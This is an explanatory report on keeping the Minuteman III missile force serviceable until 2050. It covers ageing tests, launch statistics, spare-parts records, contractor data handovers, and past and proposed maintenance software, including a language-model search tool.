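The Air Force has begun looking for ways to keep the guidance sets working until 2050. On 1 May 2026 the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center asked for information from companies that might help extend their life, with replies due on 22 May, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Air Force looks to keep Minuteman III guidance system running*. Like the notice about the AI tool, this was only a request for information. The ten-day call mentioned earlier was a repost, which probably explains why it was shorter.

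The call came with separate data requests for gyroscopes, accelerometers (which measure changes in speed), the gimbals that let the instruments turn, and the flight computer. Other requests covered a stellar sensor, navigation aids, the inertial measurement unit, the guidance architecture and the system as a whole. The documents are controlled unclassified information, so only their titles are public.

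Defence Blog infers from this level of detail that the Air Force wants to deal with individual components rather than find a complete replacement. That is possible, but the titles don't prove it, since requests about the architecture and the whole system would also make sense if the Air Force were considering a new design. The stellar sensor, which checks a missile's position against the stars, is another reason for doubt. Defence Blog treats it as part of the present missile, but the Air Force describes Minuteman III's guidance as inertial, so it may be considering adding the sensor.

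Boeing's 18-year contract for guidance repairs, announced in 2021, would also end before 2050, in about 2039. That was long enough when the Air Force expected to retire the missile in 2036, but keeping it until 2050 would leave the last 11 years without a guidance repair contract.

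## How does the Air Force judge when a part or a missile is wearing out?

To judge how much life a Minuteman III has left, engineers examine old rocket motors, measure guidance instruments and electronics, overhaul silos and launch a few missiles a year. They also count the remaining spares and track how fast the missile wings use them. Each method covers only part of the weapon, so any judgment that the force can last until 2050 depends on combining results from many sources.

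Engineers call the regular testing of stored and fielded components *ageing surveillance*. They compare each new measurement of a part with earlier measurements of the same part or similar ones, to find a trend before anything fails.

### Solid propellant hardens and cracks

The propellant in a large solid-fuel motor is usually a rubbery block of oxidizer crystals and aluminum powder, held together by a polymer binder. Over the years, oxygen and heat stiffen the binder by creating extra links between its long molecules. Moisture can weaken the bond between the binder and the crystals, and the softening agents in the rubber can seep into neighboring layers. When the temperature changes, the block and its casing expand or shrink by different amounts, which strains the propellant. Fresh propellant stretches, but brittle propellant may crack or pull away from the casing.

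Cracks are dangerous because propellant burns only on its exposed surface. A crack adds surface, so the motor produces gas faster and the pressure rises, in the worst case enough to burst the casing. Where the propellant has separated from the casing, flame can reach the casing too early.

In the laboratory, engineers cut samples from old propellant, pull them until they break and analyze their chemistry. They can also speed up aging by heating samples in an oven. A common rule of thumb is that chemical reactions double in speed with every 10°C of warming. Propellant at 60°C would therefore age 16 times as fast as propellant at 20°C, and a year in the oven would equal 16 years in a silo. The rule is rough, and a hot oven can set off reactions that hardly happen in a cool silo, so engineers need naturally aged propellant to check the oven results against.

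X-ray computed tomography can find cracks without damaging the motor. A scanner takes X-ray images from many angles, and a computer combines them into cross-sections. Hilltop Times' *Hill in Focus* (2016) shows two radiographers at Hill Air Force Base with the first-stage motor of a Peacekeeper, a larger, retired ICBM, after a scan in what the newspaper calls the world's largest such scanner. Hill can therefore scan motors at least as big as Minuteman's, but the photograph doesn't show how often it does. A scan can't detect brittle propellant that hasn't yet cracked.

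The most direct test is a static firing, in which engineers clamp a motor to a stand, ignite it and record its thrust and pressure. In 2016 the Air Force successfully fired a Minuteman II motor that was 50 years and two months old, almost four years older than any the program had fired before (Garges, 2016, *50-Year Old Minuteman Motor Passes Static Fire Test*). The result is encouraging for old propellant in general, but the motor came from an earlier model and had been in storage after its retirement. A firing also uses up the motor, so engineers can't test the same one twice.

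Northrop Grumman does some of this work for Minuteman III. Hughes reports in *Northrop Grumman awarded contract to sustain Minuteman III propulsion* that the company's propulsion support contract includes "propellant ageing-surveillance testing and analysis" and could be worth up to $2.3 billion over 18.5 years. The company won the contract after September 2020, so the full term would end in 2039 at the earliest. The test results are not public.

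### Instruments drift and small electronic parts fail

A gyroscope in a guidance set keeps a fixed direction in space, which the computer uses as a reference. Friction, tiny imbalances and changes in materials make the gyroscope turn slowly away from that direction, an error called drift. At a range of 6,000 miles, a heading error of only one hundredth of a degree would move the point of impact about 0.7 miles to one side.

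Engineers worry about a gyroscope when its drift rate changes from month to month, because then they can't predict the correction. A steady drift doesn't mean the gyroscope is worn out, since the computer can subtract the error. Engineers can measure drift without a flight, because an instrument at rest should sense only gravity and the Earth's rotation. Both are known precisely, so any other reading is an error. Engineers need each instrument's full history, because a year of readings may show it getting worse even when a single reading is within limits.

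Electronic parts age even when nobody uses them. Some capacitors, which store charge, contain a liquid that slowly dries out. Moisture can corrode resistors and change their resistance. Diodes, which should let current flow in only one direction, can begin to leak current in the opposite direction. Soldered joints crack after repeated heating and cooling. A technician can measure each part on a bench, but a circuit may work for years with several weak parts and then fail when one more drifts out of range.

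This is why Air Force officials warned GAO that ground electronics could "degrade to unacceptable levels". Diodes and resistors are cheap, but a silo's equipment contains many of them, often of about the same age, so one type could start failing at many sites within a few years. The first sign might be a rise in failures across all three wings that is too small for any one wing to notice.

### Corrosion and the eight-year overhaul

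Steel corrodes where water and oxygen reach it, and groundwater or condensation can collect in many places in an underground silo. Corrosion thins metal supports, jams moving parts and raises the electrical resistance of connectors. Inspectors can see rust on exposed surfaces. To find hidden damage, they can measure the metal's thickness with an ultrasonic gauge, which times an echo through the metal, or test a cable's insulation electrically.

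The Air Force also takes each silo and launch control center out of service every eight years for a longer overhaul, called programmed depot maintenance, which lasts about 50 days, according to the Air Force Sustainment Center's *ICBM country*. With 450 silos and 45 control centers, that means about 62 overhauls a year, with eight or nine sites out of service at any one time.

The cycle also includes the three solid-fuel stages and the small liquid-fueled engine that makes final adjustments after they burn out. *Minuteman III programmed depot maintenance* (Bradshaw, 2025) includes photographs of boosters undergoing this work at Hill in June 2025. A fixed cycle gives engineers a measurement from every site, so they can compare sites and estimate how fast damage grows. Eight years is a long time to leave a leak undetected, so engineers still depend on the wings to report problems between overhauls.

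### The three launches of 2026

The Air Force can test the motors, guidance and reentry system together under the stresses of a launch only by flying a missile. It takes a missile from one of its missile wings, replaces the warhead with one or more unarmed test reentry vehicles and launches it from Vandenberg. The reentry vehicles usually travel about 4,200 miles to a test site at Kwajalein Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The Air Force calls these launches "Glory Trips".

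The Air Force made three Minuteman III test launches in 2026. The first, on 3 March, carried two test reentry vehicles (Air Force Global Strike Command, *GT 255*, 2026). Glory Trip 256 followed on 20 May, using a missile that maintainers had brought from Malmstrom (Wilson, *Malmstrom Airmen execute Glory Trip 256*, 2026). Glory Trip 257 took place on 17 November. Air Force Global Strike Command has completed more than 300 Minuteman III test launches, according to Minot Daily News' *ICBM test launch verifies system reliability* (2026).

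Sources differ on how many test launches the Air Force usually conducts each year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Global Strike Command Launches Minuteman ICBM Test* (2026) gives two to three, while a command spokesperson quoted in KEYT's *Unarmed Minuteman III ICBM successfully test launched from Vandenberg SFB Wednesday* (2025) said three to four. Three launches in 2026 fit both ranges. More than 300 launches since 1970 would average over five a year, so the Air Force now tests less often than it once did, even though the missiles are reaching ages at which none have been flown before.

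Part of the reduction was deliberate. Strategic Command officials told GAO that in March 2020 the Secretary of Defense granted the Air Force a waiver to fly fewer tests each year, to save parts for later ones. Even so, the limited supply of parts puts flight tests after 2030 at risk, and program officials expect to need tests through 2045. At three tests a year, testing from 2027 through 2045 would use 57 missiles. GAO found that the Air Force had no plan for meeting this need and recommended that it quickly write one with the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the warheads.

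Each test launch uses up parts that could have kept another missile in service, but skipping a launch means the Air Force collects less data. The Air Force also regards the tests as a signal to allies and adversaries, which gives it a reason to keep launching that has little to do with engineering. The number of launches may therefore differ from what a statistician would choose.

In November 2023 the Air Force deliberately destroyed a missile in flight after something went wrong during a test, according to Associated Press' *Air Force terminates missile test flight due to anomaly* (2023).

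### What a handful of launches can prove

Suppose that every launch has the same probability of success, R. The chance that n launches in a row all succeed is Rⁿ. To find out how unreliable the missiles could be despite such a run, statisticians look for the value of R at which it would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving Rⁿ = 0.05 gives

R = 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95 percent lower bound on reliability, meaning the lowest reliability that the test results are not strong evidence against. For four successes in four launches it is 0.47, so four perfect launches would not be very surprising even if only about half of all missiles worked. The bound is not a best estimate of the missile's reliability.

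The table also shows the bound when one launch fails. In that case, R is the value at which the chance of one failure or none is 5 percent.

| Launches | Lower bound, no failures | Lower bound, one failure | Time needed at three a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 16 months |
| 12 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 4 years |
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 10 years |
| 299 | 0.99 | 0.98 | About 100 years |

By the same formula, the single successful firing of the 50-year-old motor gives a lower bound of 0.05 on reliability, so it provides almost no information about other motors of that age.

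A small number of launches is also a poor way to detect a decline in reliability. If the true reliability fell from 0.95 to 0.85, a serious decline for a nuclear weapon, a year's three launches would still all succeed 61 percent of the time. Including all 300 or so past launches doesn't solve the problem, because most of them tested younger missiles, many with parts that the Air Force has since replaced.

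The formula assumes that launches are independent, that every missile is equally reliable, and that the tested missiles are typical of those in silos. But reliability changes with age, and a shared defect, such as a bad batch of capacitors, would mean that launch results aren't independent. Preparation may also make the tested missiles less typical. Crews take the missile apart at its home site and truck it to California, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Test Launches Unarmed ICBM with Two Reentry Vehicles*, and Wilson describes months of planning and technical work before Glory Trip 256. The crew might fix a fault that would have stopped the missile from launching from its own silo. The journey could also introduce a fault, which would make the test too pessimistic.

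Sensors record pressures, voltages and steering errors throughout each launch, so engineers can detect a motor that burned slightly too fast even when the flight succeeds. They also use data from tests of individual components, which cost less than launches and can number in the hundreds. If a computer passes 299 bench tests without a failure, the lower bound on its reliability is 0.99. If a missile depended on only five such components, multiplying their bounds would give 0.95 for the whole missile, which is a cautious figure but still higher than 30 perfect launches could support.

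Bench tests, though, can miss a loose connection between two good components or a fault that appears only under the vibration of a launch. Engineers need test flights to check for such faults, but they still need the component data to estimate reliability precisely. They can combine the two kinds of data only if they know which version of each part flew and which version passed the bench test.

### How long would a stock of spares last?

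A part can also reach the end of its useful life because the replacements run out. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the Air Force had 120 spares of a part that nobody makes any more, used 8 a year and could not repair the ones that failed. The spares would last 120 ÷ 8 = 15 years. If the Air Force had 120 in January 2027, they would run out in January 2042.

Old parts tend to fail more often, however. If use grew by 5 percent a year, the Air Force would need 8 spares in the first year, 8.4 in the second and about 13 in the eleventh. The time t at which the stock ran out would satisfy

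8 × (1.05ᵗ − 1) ÷ 0.05 = 120

so t = ln 1.75 ÷ ln 1.05, or about 11.5 years. The date moves forward from January 2042 to the middle of 2038, although the present stock and the present rate of use are exactly the same.

Errors in the records move it further. Twenty of the spares might be the wrong version, damaged or missing from the shelf. A technician might also fix one failure a year with a part from a private stock and never report it, making real use 9 a year instead of the recorded 8.

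| Real situation | Years until the stock runs out, steady use | With use growing 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 120 good spares, 8 used a year | 15.0 | 11.5 |
| 100 good spares, 8 used a year | 12.5 | 10.0 |
| 120 good spares, 9 used a year | 13.3 | 10.5 |
| 100 good spares, 9 used a year | 11.1 | 9.1 |

With both errors and growing use, the spares would run out in early 2036, about six years earlier than a planner would estimate by dividing 120 by 8. A company might need several of those years to design and test a substitute. The growth rate is the hardest number to get right, because a few extra failures in one year could be chance or the start of a trend. Planners need a long and complete record of failures to tell the difference.

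### The inspector general's findings in 2014

In December 2014 the Defense Department's inspector general found that the Air Force had no such record for much of its Minuteman III support equipment. The report (DoD OIG, 2014; DODIG-2015-051) covers test equipment, ground systems, handling equipment and the vehicles that carry missile parts, but not the rocket motors, guidance or reentry system. The inspector general's main conclusion was that the Air Force might not be able to keep the missile in service until 2030, as the law then required, unless senior leaders acted.

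Maintainers commonly hoarded parts and repaired equipment themselves instead of ordering replacements, though neither practice was authorized. They did so because some parts took years to arrive and orders could be wrong. In one order of 75 containers, 52 were the wrong item. But a repair that bypasses the supply system isn't recorded as demand, so the Air Force buys fewer parts, and the resulting shortages give maintainers more reason to hoard.

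The supply software made matters worse by deleting a part's information, including its stock number, if a base did not order the part for 18 months. Many Minuteman III parts fail less often than that, so planners lost the records they needed to calculate failure rates. Because of the deletions, two-thirds of orders for ICBM parts went through as "first time demand", as if no one had ever needed the part before, and maintainers spent hours finding the stock numbers again in their technical manuals. Some told the inspectors that they relied more on Google than on government systems.

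The cost of replacing batteries can also distort the evidence. In 2010, 58 emergency batteries failed at launch control sites and 44 at silos. In 2012, the price of a silo battery rose by 67 percent to $12,599. Squadrons responded by putting off periodic tests, especially of older batteries, to avoid having to replace any that failed. A drop in recorded failures after that could simply mean that squadrons were doing fewer tests.

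DoD OIG also found many parts that nobody made any more. The Air Force had given little thought to their future supply because it had planned for only a short service life. For example, components were no longer available for the auxiliary power unit on the transporter that lifts missiles into their silos. If one component broke, the whole unit had to be replaced, and few units were left. Reengineering an obsolete part and updating its manual could take almost five years, partly because the Air Force was short of engineers.

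Substitute parts could also cause problems. One replacement motor for a platform used inside the silo had the wrong plug, a misplaced electrical box and a cable that was too short. Maintainers rebuilt such motors to make them fit, and the supply system never recorded the mistake. In a more serious case, the Defense Logistics Agency removed from the catalog entries of some parts the requirement that they withstand the effects of a nuclear explosion. The Air Force then had orders for those parts frozen, and officials began reviewing all 3,913 parts that carried the requirement. An ordinary inspection would probably have missed the error, because a part without this protection can work normally in peacetime.

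The agency reported that 95 percent of the missile's consumable parts were available, above the target of 90 percent. But this figure left out some of the consumable parts for support equipment, silos and control centers, where many of the shortages were.

### What has become public since

The Air Force accepted the recommendations and promised the first forecast of ICBM parts requirements, through fiscal year 2017. It had already moved parts funding from individual units into a central account. The eight-year overhaul is another change, because in 2014 the weapon system did not have a complete depot maintenance program. DoD OIG noted that the Air Force had built its maintenance process around flying hours, a measure that doesn't work for a missile that has sat on alert since 1970.

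There is no public information on whether the forecasts became accurate, and the inspector general's 2024 evaluation is secret. The shortages continued. Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told senators that the military had only two of one type of switch left for the launch control centers, according to Defense Daily's *U.S. Strategic Command "Down to Two of a Particular Type of Switch"*. In 2025 GAO still called parts obsolescence a growing concern.

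Since 2021, Global Strike Command has also built computer models to study the risks of switching to Sentinel. One, called "alert availability", helps planners balance Sentinel deliveries against the number of missiles that must stay ready. A model that assumed steady use of spares would give overly optimistic results if failures were rising.

The Air Force seems to expect more repairs, judging by its spending plans. It forecast almost $558 million for Minuteman modifications and research in 2028, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine gives the 2027 request as "nearly $86.5 billion", but it must mean million, since it describes the 2028 figure as larger. If so, planned spending rises more than sixfold in a year.

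### The contaminated test kits of August 2026

Support equipment can also become unusable for reasons that failure counts would not predict. In August 2026 an airman at F.E. Warren came into contact with residue on a component of an AN/PRM-10, a signal generator for checking the missile system's communications, while inspecting it. Tests found polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), toxic chemicals once widely used in electrical devices. The airman received medical attention and returned to duty with no adverse effects, according to Air Force Global Strike Command.

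Slayton (2026) explains in *Air Force 'immediately' stops use of Minuteman III communications testers* that the United States banned PCBs in the 1970s, but traces still turn up in old equipment. The Air Force inspected all eight of its AN/PRM-10 communications testers within three days and found possible residue on six. It stopped using all of them while it waited for test results, and units switched to a modern tester without PCBs. Slayton describes this as a change at F.E. Warren, but the official announcement covers the whole missile force.

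The command said the change had no effect on the mission, which is plausible because a replacement was already available. Without one, the missile force would have gone from eight testers to none in a few days, even if all eight still worked. A forecast based on past breakdowns would not have predicted this loss.

Officials are now trying to identify other test equipment that may contain PCBs. Inspectors can look for residue, but some sealed components may not have leaked yet. To find those, the program office needs to know which components went into each piece of equipment and when they were last replaced. That information may exist only in old drawings and repair records.

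## What became of earlier attempts to join up maintenance data?

The Air Force acknowledges in its 2026 notice that earlier attempts to build a central digital system for Minuteman III failed "due to a range of challenges". Breaking Defense, which quotes the phrase, doesn't list the attempts or the challenges. At least four software projects have tried to organize part of the missile's data since about 2019. None has published measured results, so calling any of them a failure would be guesswork.

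Two larger military programs, the F-35 fighter's logistics system and the software the Air Force uses to predict aircraft failures, are much better documented.

### The Teamcenter hub

In 2021 the Minuteman III program office announced that it had hired Sabel Systems to build a data hub with Teamcenter, a commercial program for managing engineering data. The office wanted the hub to organize its data, manage work across the organization and show the missile fleet's condition. Staff were adding 3-D drawings of components that maintainers at the missile wings could use later. The office's director also expected the hub to supply data for designing Sentinel.

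The office did not plan to digitize all of Minuteman III. McCrea, one of its officers, wrote in *Minuteman III program embraces digital sustainment tool* that doing so "would not be cost effective" so late in the missile's life. He expected the changeover to Sentinel to take 18 years, which would have meant finishing in about 2039.

That judgment depends heavily on when the missiles retire. Suppose, with invented figures, that digitizing one subsystem's records cost $20 million and saved $1 million a year. Over 18 years the office would lose $2 million. If it digitized the records in 2026 and kept the missiles until 2050, it would have 24 years of savings and a net gain of $4 million. Sentinel's delay may therefore have made some projects worthwhile that were not in 2021, although the savings would shrink as missiles left service.

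No results from the hub are public. The Air Force still counted about 60 disconnected systems in 2026, so the hub evidently didn't replace them all, but McCrea had promised only selected improvements. Teamcenter may be one of the 60. Of the known projects, it comes closest to the "central digital system" that the Air Force says it failed to build. The Air Force could also be referring to older projects, since McCrea mentions "various initiatives" over the previous five years without naming them.

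Staff have to load drawings and records into this kind of hub and keep them current. In 2026 the Air Force asked for a tool that would collate data from existing sources in near-real time, which would reduce that work.

### Schedules, failure forecasts and suppliers

Global Strike Command has tried to improve scheduling at the missile wings with a tool called Aurora. The Cyber Innovation Center in Louisiana, which runs an innovation hub for the command, hired Stottler Henke Associates to put the tool on Air Force networks, according to Green's *CIC, government collaboration refines software for Global Strike missileers*. All three wings would manage their schedules in one place.

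In 2025 Aurora was still a prototype. The developers had to finish a basic version for testing, and the command would decide what to do with it after the tests. No test results are public. Aurora would plan future work, so it would overlap with the 2026 tool only where a planner needs a site's repair history. A better schedule could help because the wings try to combine jobs that require taking the same missile off alert.

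Virtualitics, a California software company, began working for Global Strike Command in about 2019 under a small-business research contract. In November 2022 it announced an expansion covering failure forecasts, inventories, supply chains and staffing for bombers and ICBMs, according to AIwire's *Air Force Looks to AI to Help Maintain Bombers, ICBMs*. The software would recommend which parts to replace and explain each recommendation in writing. It would also account for parts supply and maintainers' schedules.

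The published case for the software was mostly about aircraft. AIwire cited the bombers' poor readiness rates, and a retired general quoted in the company's press release talked about finding out that an aircraft needs a major repair before it deploys. No measured result for the missiles has become public. Good results with bombers wouldn't prove that the software works for missiles, because a missile in a silo has no flying hours and produces different data. Software that recommends replacements also goes further than a tool for finding records.

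Supply-chain software from Govini, now called Air, has the clearest record of continued use. The company began supporting Minuteman III in 2022, and by September 2025 it had renewed its partnership with BAE Systems for a fourth year. Govini (2025) describes a program called Ark that combines government and commercial data. Engineers and program managers use it to see which parts are hard to obtain and look for alternative parts or suppliers.

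In July 2026 the company announced a $31 million Pentagon contract that runs until June 2029, which is about $10 million a year. It covers obsolete parts for Minuteman III and purchasing for Sentinel, and the work will take place in the ICBM program offices at Hill, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Air Wins Department of War Contract for ICBM Supply Chain Oversight Support*.

Govini refers to "proven results" but gives no numbers. The renewals are some evidence that users find the software helpful, since BAE and the Air Force could have stopped paying, but they are not a measure of how many shortages Ark found early or missed.

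Ark is mainly for studying suppliers, whereas the new tool would search the missile's own drawings and repair records. An engineer could use them together, for example by learning from Ark that nobody makes a certain capacitor any more, then using the new tool to find every guidance set that contains one.

### What happens to the data when the contractor changes?

Contractors hold some of the missile's data, so a change of contractor can make the data harder to find or understand. BAE, which manages some of it, won its integration contract in July 2013. The contract was for eight years and $534 million, according to GovCon Wire, but it lasted almost 12 years and grew to $1.9 billion. In 2025, one day before the contract expired, the Air Force extended the work to July 2027 for nearly $1.2 billion more, as Defense Daily's *USAF Awards BAE Systems Nearly $1.2 Billion Extension for ICBM Support*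 reported.

The Air Force had planned to replace that contract with an 18-year one worth up to $12 billion. It chose BAE in the summer of 2022, but two competitors, Guidehouse and Jacobs, protested successfully to GAO, which told the Air Force to reevaluate the offers. The Air Force then chose Guidehouse, and BAE protested. GAO upheld that protest too, according to Washington Technology's *GAO sides with BAE in latest dispute over $12B weapons support contract* (2024).

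On 12 August 2024 the Air Force told GAO that it was canceling the contract. GovExec's *Air Force scraps $12B Sentinel systems integration contract* (2024) attributes this to the protests. Defense Daily's *U.S. Air Force Informs GAO of Cancellation of Up to $12 Billion* also notes that the Air Force was pulling back work on Sentinel at the time, after the cost breach. Both reasons are plausible, because the contract covered both missiles and nobody knew how much support Sentinel would need, or when.

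BAE will therefore have done the work for 14 years instead of eight. That has probably helped keep the data in order, because the people who know it have had less reason to leave. It also means the Air Force depends more on one company's knowledge. If Amentum takes over the work under the order it won on 30 November 2026, the two companies will have about eight months for the handover. The losing bidder might also protest, as losing bidders did successfully in 2022 and 2024.

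Copying the files would be the easy part of a handover. Suppose BAE's staff used the code "R3" for a part that had been repaired but not yet tested. If nobody told Amentum's engineers, they might assume an R3 part was ready for use. The new contractor would also need licenses for any software that reads the files, and permission to see restricted records.

More companies will probably hold parts of the data in future. The separate competition for IT support could leave a third company running the servers. Air has its own supply data, and Boeing and Northrop Grumman produce repair and test records. Whoever builds the AI tool may need to arrange access with all of them. Air's software should remain in use after the change, because its latest contract is with the Pentagon and runs almost two years longer than BAE's.

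The Air Force can reduce these problems by settling ownership in the contract. In 2023 its Life Cycle Management Center, AFLCMC, asked companies for a system to manage technical manuals, mostly for aircraft. AFLCMC's *Project CSDB* (2023) specifies that the government will own the database, its rules and the data created during the contract. The Air Force would license rather than own the program used to view and edit the manuals, so it could later switch programs without losing its data. The contractor also had to prove that the database could connect to an existing Air Force logistics system.

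### The F-35 and its missing part records

Lockheed Martin built the F-35's Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS) to handle maintenance, spare parts, mission planning and training together. The Pentagon early on estimated its cost at about $17 billion. The F-35 program office could not tell GAO how much it had spent on ALIS, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

Certain F-35 parts have an electronic record of their history and remaining life. Under program policy, an aircraft may fly only when all the records for its installed parts are in ALIS. If a mechanic correctly installs a good part but its record is missing, ALIS signals that the aircraft should stay on the ground. The squadron's leaders must then either leave a working fighter idle or overrule the software.

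Maurer (2020), a GAO director, testified in *F-35 Sustainment* that users had this problem at all five bases GAO visited. Users at one base said their leaders commonly let aircraft fly with more than 20 faulty or missing records. The table gives the bases' own figures and converts them into more familiar units, counting 2,000 hours as a year's work for one person.

| What users or officials at one base reported | Amount | Roughly equivalent to |
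|---|---|---|
| Faulty or missing records during six months of 2019 | Up to 400 problems a week | Nearly 60 a day |
| Tracking by hand what ALIS should have captured | 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year | Two and a half to five full-time workers |
| Aircraft grounded because of ALIS, October 2018 to September 2019 | 16,221 hours | Nearly two aircraft idle all year |
| The same at another base, fiscal year 2018 | 3,264 hours | One aircraft idle for four and a half months |

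The grounded hours came to 2 percent of possible flight hours at one base and 0.5 percent at the other. Those figures leave out cases in which leaders overruled ALIS and let the aircraft fly. Nobody knew the effect on the whole fleet, because the program recorded such groundings as supply or maintenance problems.

Users coped by keeping their own spreadsheets, but they told GAO that someone could overlook an important item in one. They also said that squadrons accustomed to ignoring false alerts might ignore a real one. Minuteman III maintainers had worked around their own supply system in much the same way.

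ALIS did improve, and users said it processed data faster than it had five years earlier. Testers compared each new version with the last on measures such as screen download times, but the Pentagon had never defined how well ALIS needed to work, so a new version could count as progress and still work poorly. GAO had recommended proper performance measures in September 2014.

The Pentagon also had trouble getting ALIS's source code from Lockheed Martin, and it could not take over the software's development without that code. The data passed through the contractor's computers, and a senior official told Congress that this had made it unclear who owned the data.

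### A new system with old software

In early 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), and the transition is still under way. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, found at one stage that units were receiving ODIN hardware but running ALIS software on it. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin had a $47.6 million order for logistics and mission-planning hardware that included further work on the transition, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software* (2026).

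The test office's March 2026 annual assessment, DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, still describes ALIS as the system for tracking maintenance. It recommends correcting known cybersecurity faults in ALIS before moving the software to ODIN, because the faults could carry over. ALIS also can't automatically record when a pilot has to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight. Pilots have tended not to report every restart, so the statistics overstate the aircraft's reliability. ODIN would have the same problem unless its developers added automatic recording.

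In April 2026 the Pentagon gave GAO evidence that it had begun measuring ODIN's performance properly, more than 11 years after GAO first recommended doing so for ALIS. The measures include how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks and how the system affects the share of aircraft able to fly a mission, according to the updated web page for GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020).

That share fell from 67 percent in fiscal year 2021 to 44 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Air Force officials attributed the drop in 2025 to scarce parts, corrosion work and new aircraft that arrived unfit for missions because their software was late. This evidence does not show that ALIS or ODIN caused the decline.

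But the records are still poor. The Pentagon doesn't know how many F-35 spare parts it has bought or where they all are. Many entries in its property database were incomplete, and the database did not record changes as they happened. The program office had not made a contractor supply data on the government property it held, though the contract required it. Writing data rights into a contract, as AFLCMC did in 2023, therefore helps only if officials insist on getting the data.

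The F-35 program now wants an extra $13.7 billion through fiscal year 2031 to improve readiness, more than half of it for spare parts and repair materials. Without accurate records, it could buy parts it already owns. GAO also found that the recovery plan addresses all the main problems the agency had identified except access to technical data, such as the information maintainers need for certain corrosion repairs and currently have to get from contractors.

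### Predicting failures in aircraft

*Predictive maintenance* means replacing a part when data suggests it is about to fail, instead of waiting for a fixed date or a breakdown. The Air Force's official system, or "system of record", for this work is the Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), according to Hardin, in *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit*. The company C3 AI supplies PANDA.

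AFLCMC's *PANDA* describes two methods. In the first, software analyzes a component's past failures to estimate when others like it will fail. This can work on a part with no sensors, but it needs a long and accurate failure history. In the second, software checks readings from an aircraft's sensors for signs that a particular component is getting worse. This can detect an individual faulty part, but only if there is a sensor in the right place.

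Minuteman III would be a hard case for both. Deleted stock information and unrecorded repairs have left gaps in its failure history. Sensors could help with equipment that runs continuously in the silos, but a sensor on a pump won't detect aging propellant. Adding sensors to a nuclear weapon system would also require testing and approval.

In May 2025 the Air Force raised the limit on C3 AI's contract from $100 million to $450 million, with work continuing until October 2029. PANDA could support hundreds of aircraft, including the B-1 bomber and the C-17 transport, according to GovCon Wire's *Air Force Awards $450M Contract Modification to C3 AI*. C3 AI (2025) said the Air Force had used all of the first $100 million, and that the expansion would support "weapons systems, and ground assets" as well as aircraft. Nothing public indicates that these include Minuteman III.

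The larger contract is a sign of confidence, but it doesn't show what the program has achieved. AFLCMC reports that its predictive maintenance program saves "thousands of maintenance hours every year", but gives no exact figure or method. Even 10,000 hours at an assumed $100 an hour would be worth only $1 million a year, far too little to justify a $100 million contract. Most of the program's value would have to come from other benefits, such as keeping aircraft available or avoiding damage.

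Officials have made much larger claims for military predictive maintenance as a whole, estimating that it had saved hundreds of millions of dollars and made more vehicles available (Cohen, 2022, *Predictive maintenance works. Why isn't the military using it more?*). A GAO audit released four days before that article gives reason to treat such estimates carefully.

### GAO's 16 recommendations

The Pentagon issued its first predictive maintenance policy in 2002, but GAO's *Military Readiness* (2022) found that the services had made little progress until recently. They were running pilot programs but did not regularly replace parts based on predictions. They could give examples of success, including cases in which Army and Navy aircraft may have avoided accidents, but they generally had no metrics for judging whether predictive maintenance worked overall.

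Some obstacles had little to do with the software. Units normally ordered a part after the old one broke, so predicting a failure was of limited use until the services changed their ordering rules. Some services had begun to let units order earlier. GAO also found that changing the working culture would need sustained attention from leaders.

GAO made 16 recommendations, four for each service. Half were about organizing and planning the work, and half were about setting metrics and monitoring results. The table shows how many each service had carried out by GAO's latest update, in January 2026.

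| Service | Organizing and planning | Measuring results |
|---|---|---|
| Army | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Marine Corps | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Navy | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Air Force | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Total | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The services found it much easier to appoint an office and write a plan than to measure their results. The Air Force expected to have quantifiable goals by December 2025 and a process for monitoring results by June 2026, but in January it had not given GAO an update on either. It had already increased PANDA's contract limit by $350 million. If the Air Force has evaluated PANDA internally, it has not published the evaluation.

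The Navy's progress suggests that measurement is possible. Its metrics include maintenance hours per flight hour and the average time between failures, and in April 2025 it issued guidance on reporting such measures annually. The Air Force could not use these metrics as they are for Minuteman III and would need measures such as hours off alert, unplanned visits to a silo, or failures per year for each type of part. The audit covered aircraft, ships and ground combat systems, so it offers no direct evidence about ICBMs.

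### How can anyone tell whether a prediction was right?

Predictive maintenance is hard to evaluate because acting on a prediction usually prevents anyone from seeing whether it was correct. If maintainers remove a part that the software predicts will fail next month, they won't find out whether it would have lasted another ten years.

Engineers can partly check the software's warnings by testing the removed parts at a depot. If the software flagged 100 parts and tests found damage in 40, the other 60 may have been false alarms, although some could have had faults that the tests missed. Engineers would also need to count the parts that failed without warning. Otherwise, software that flagged only the most obvious cases could appear almost perfect.

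Comparing units would provide stronger evidence. One squadron could follow the software's recommendations for a year while a similar squadron kept to the normal schedule, and engineers could then compare their breakdowns and use of spares. But there are only three missile wings, and parts may fail only once in many years, so a year might not produce enough failures to show a difference.

False alarms matter more when nobody makes replacement parts. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 120 spares would last 15 years if the Air Force used 8 a year. If predictions led maintainers to also replace two working parts a year, and those parts could not go back into stock, the spares would last only 12 years. Software could therefore reduce breakdowns and still shorten the missile's life.

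### What would be different this time?

Language models can read maintenance reports, spreadsheets and notes that nobody has converted into a standard form, which removes at least one obstacle an earlier hub would have faced. The program office may no longer have to digitize and relabel everything before it gets any benefit, so a search tool could be practical where a complete central library was too expensive.

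However, a language model can't restore a stock number that the supply system deleted, or read data that a contractor is entitled to withhold. It may retrieve both an engineer's private spreadsheet and the official record, which would expose errors that have gone unnoticed for years. Somebody would then have to find out which is right and correct the source. Otherwise staff would run into the same conflict at the next search, and might start keeping their own records of the tool's mistakes, as F-35 mechanics did with ALIS.

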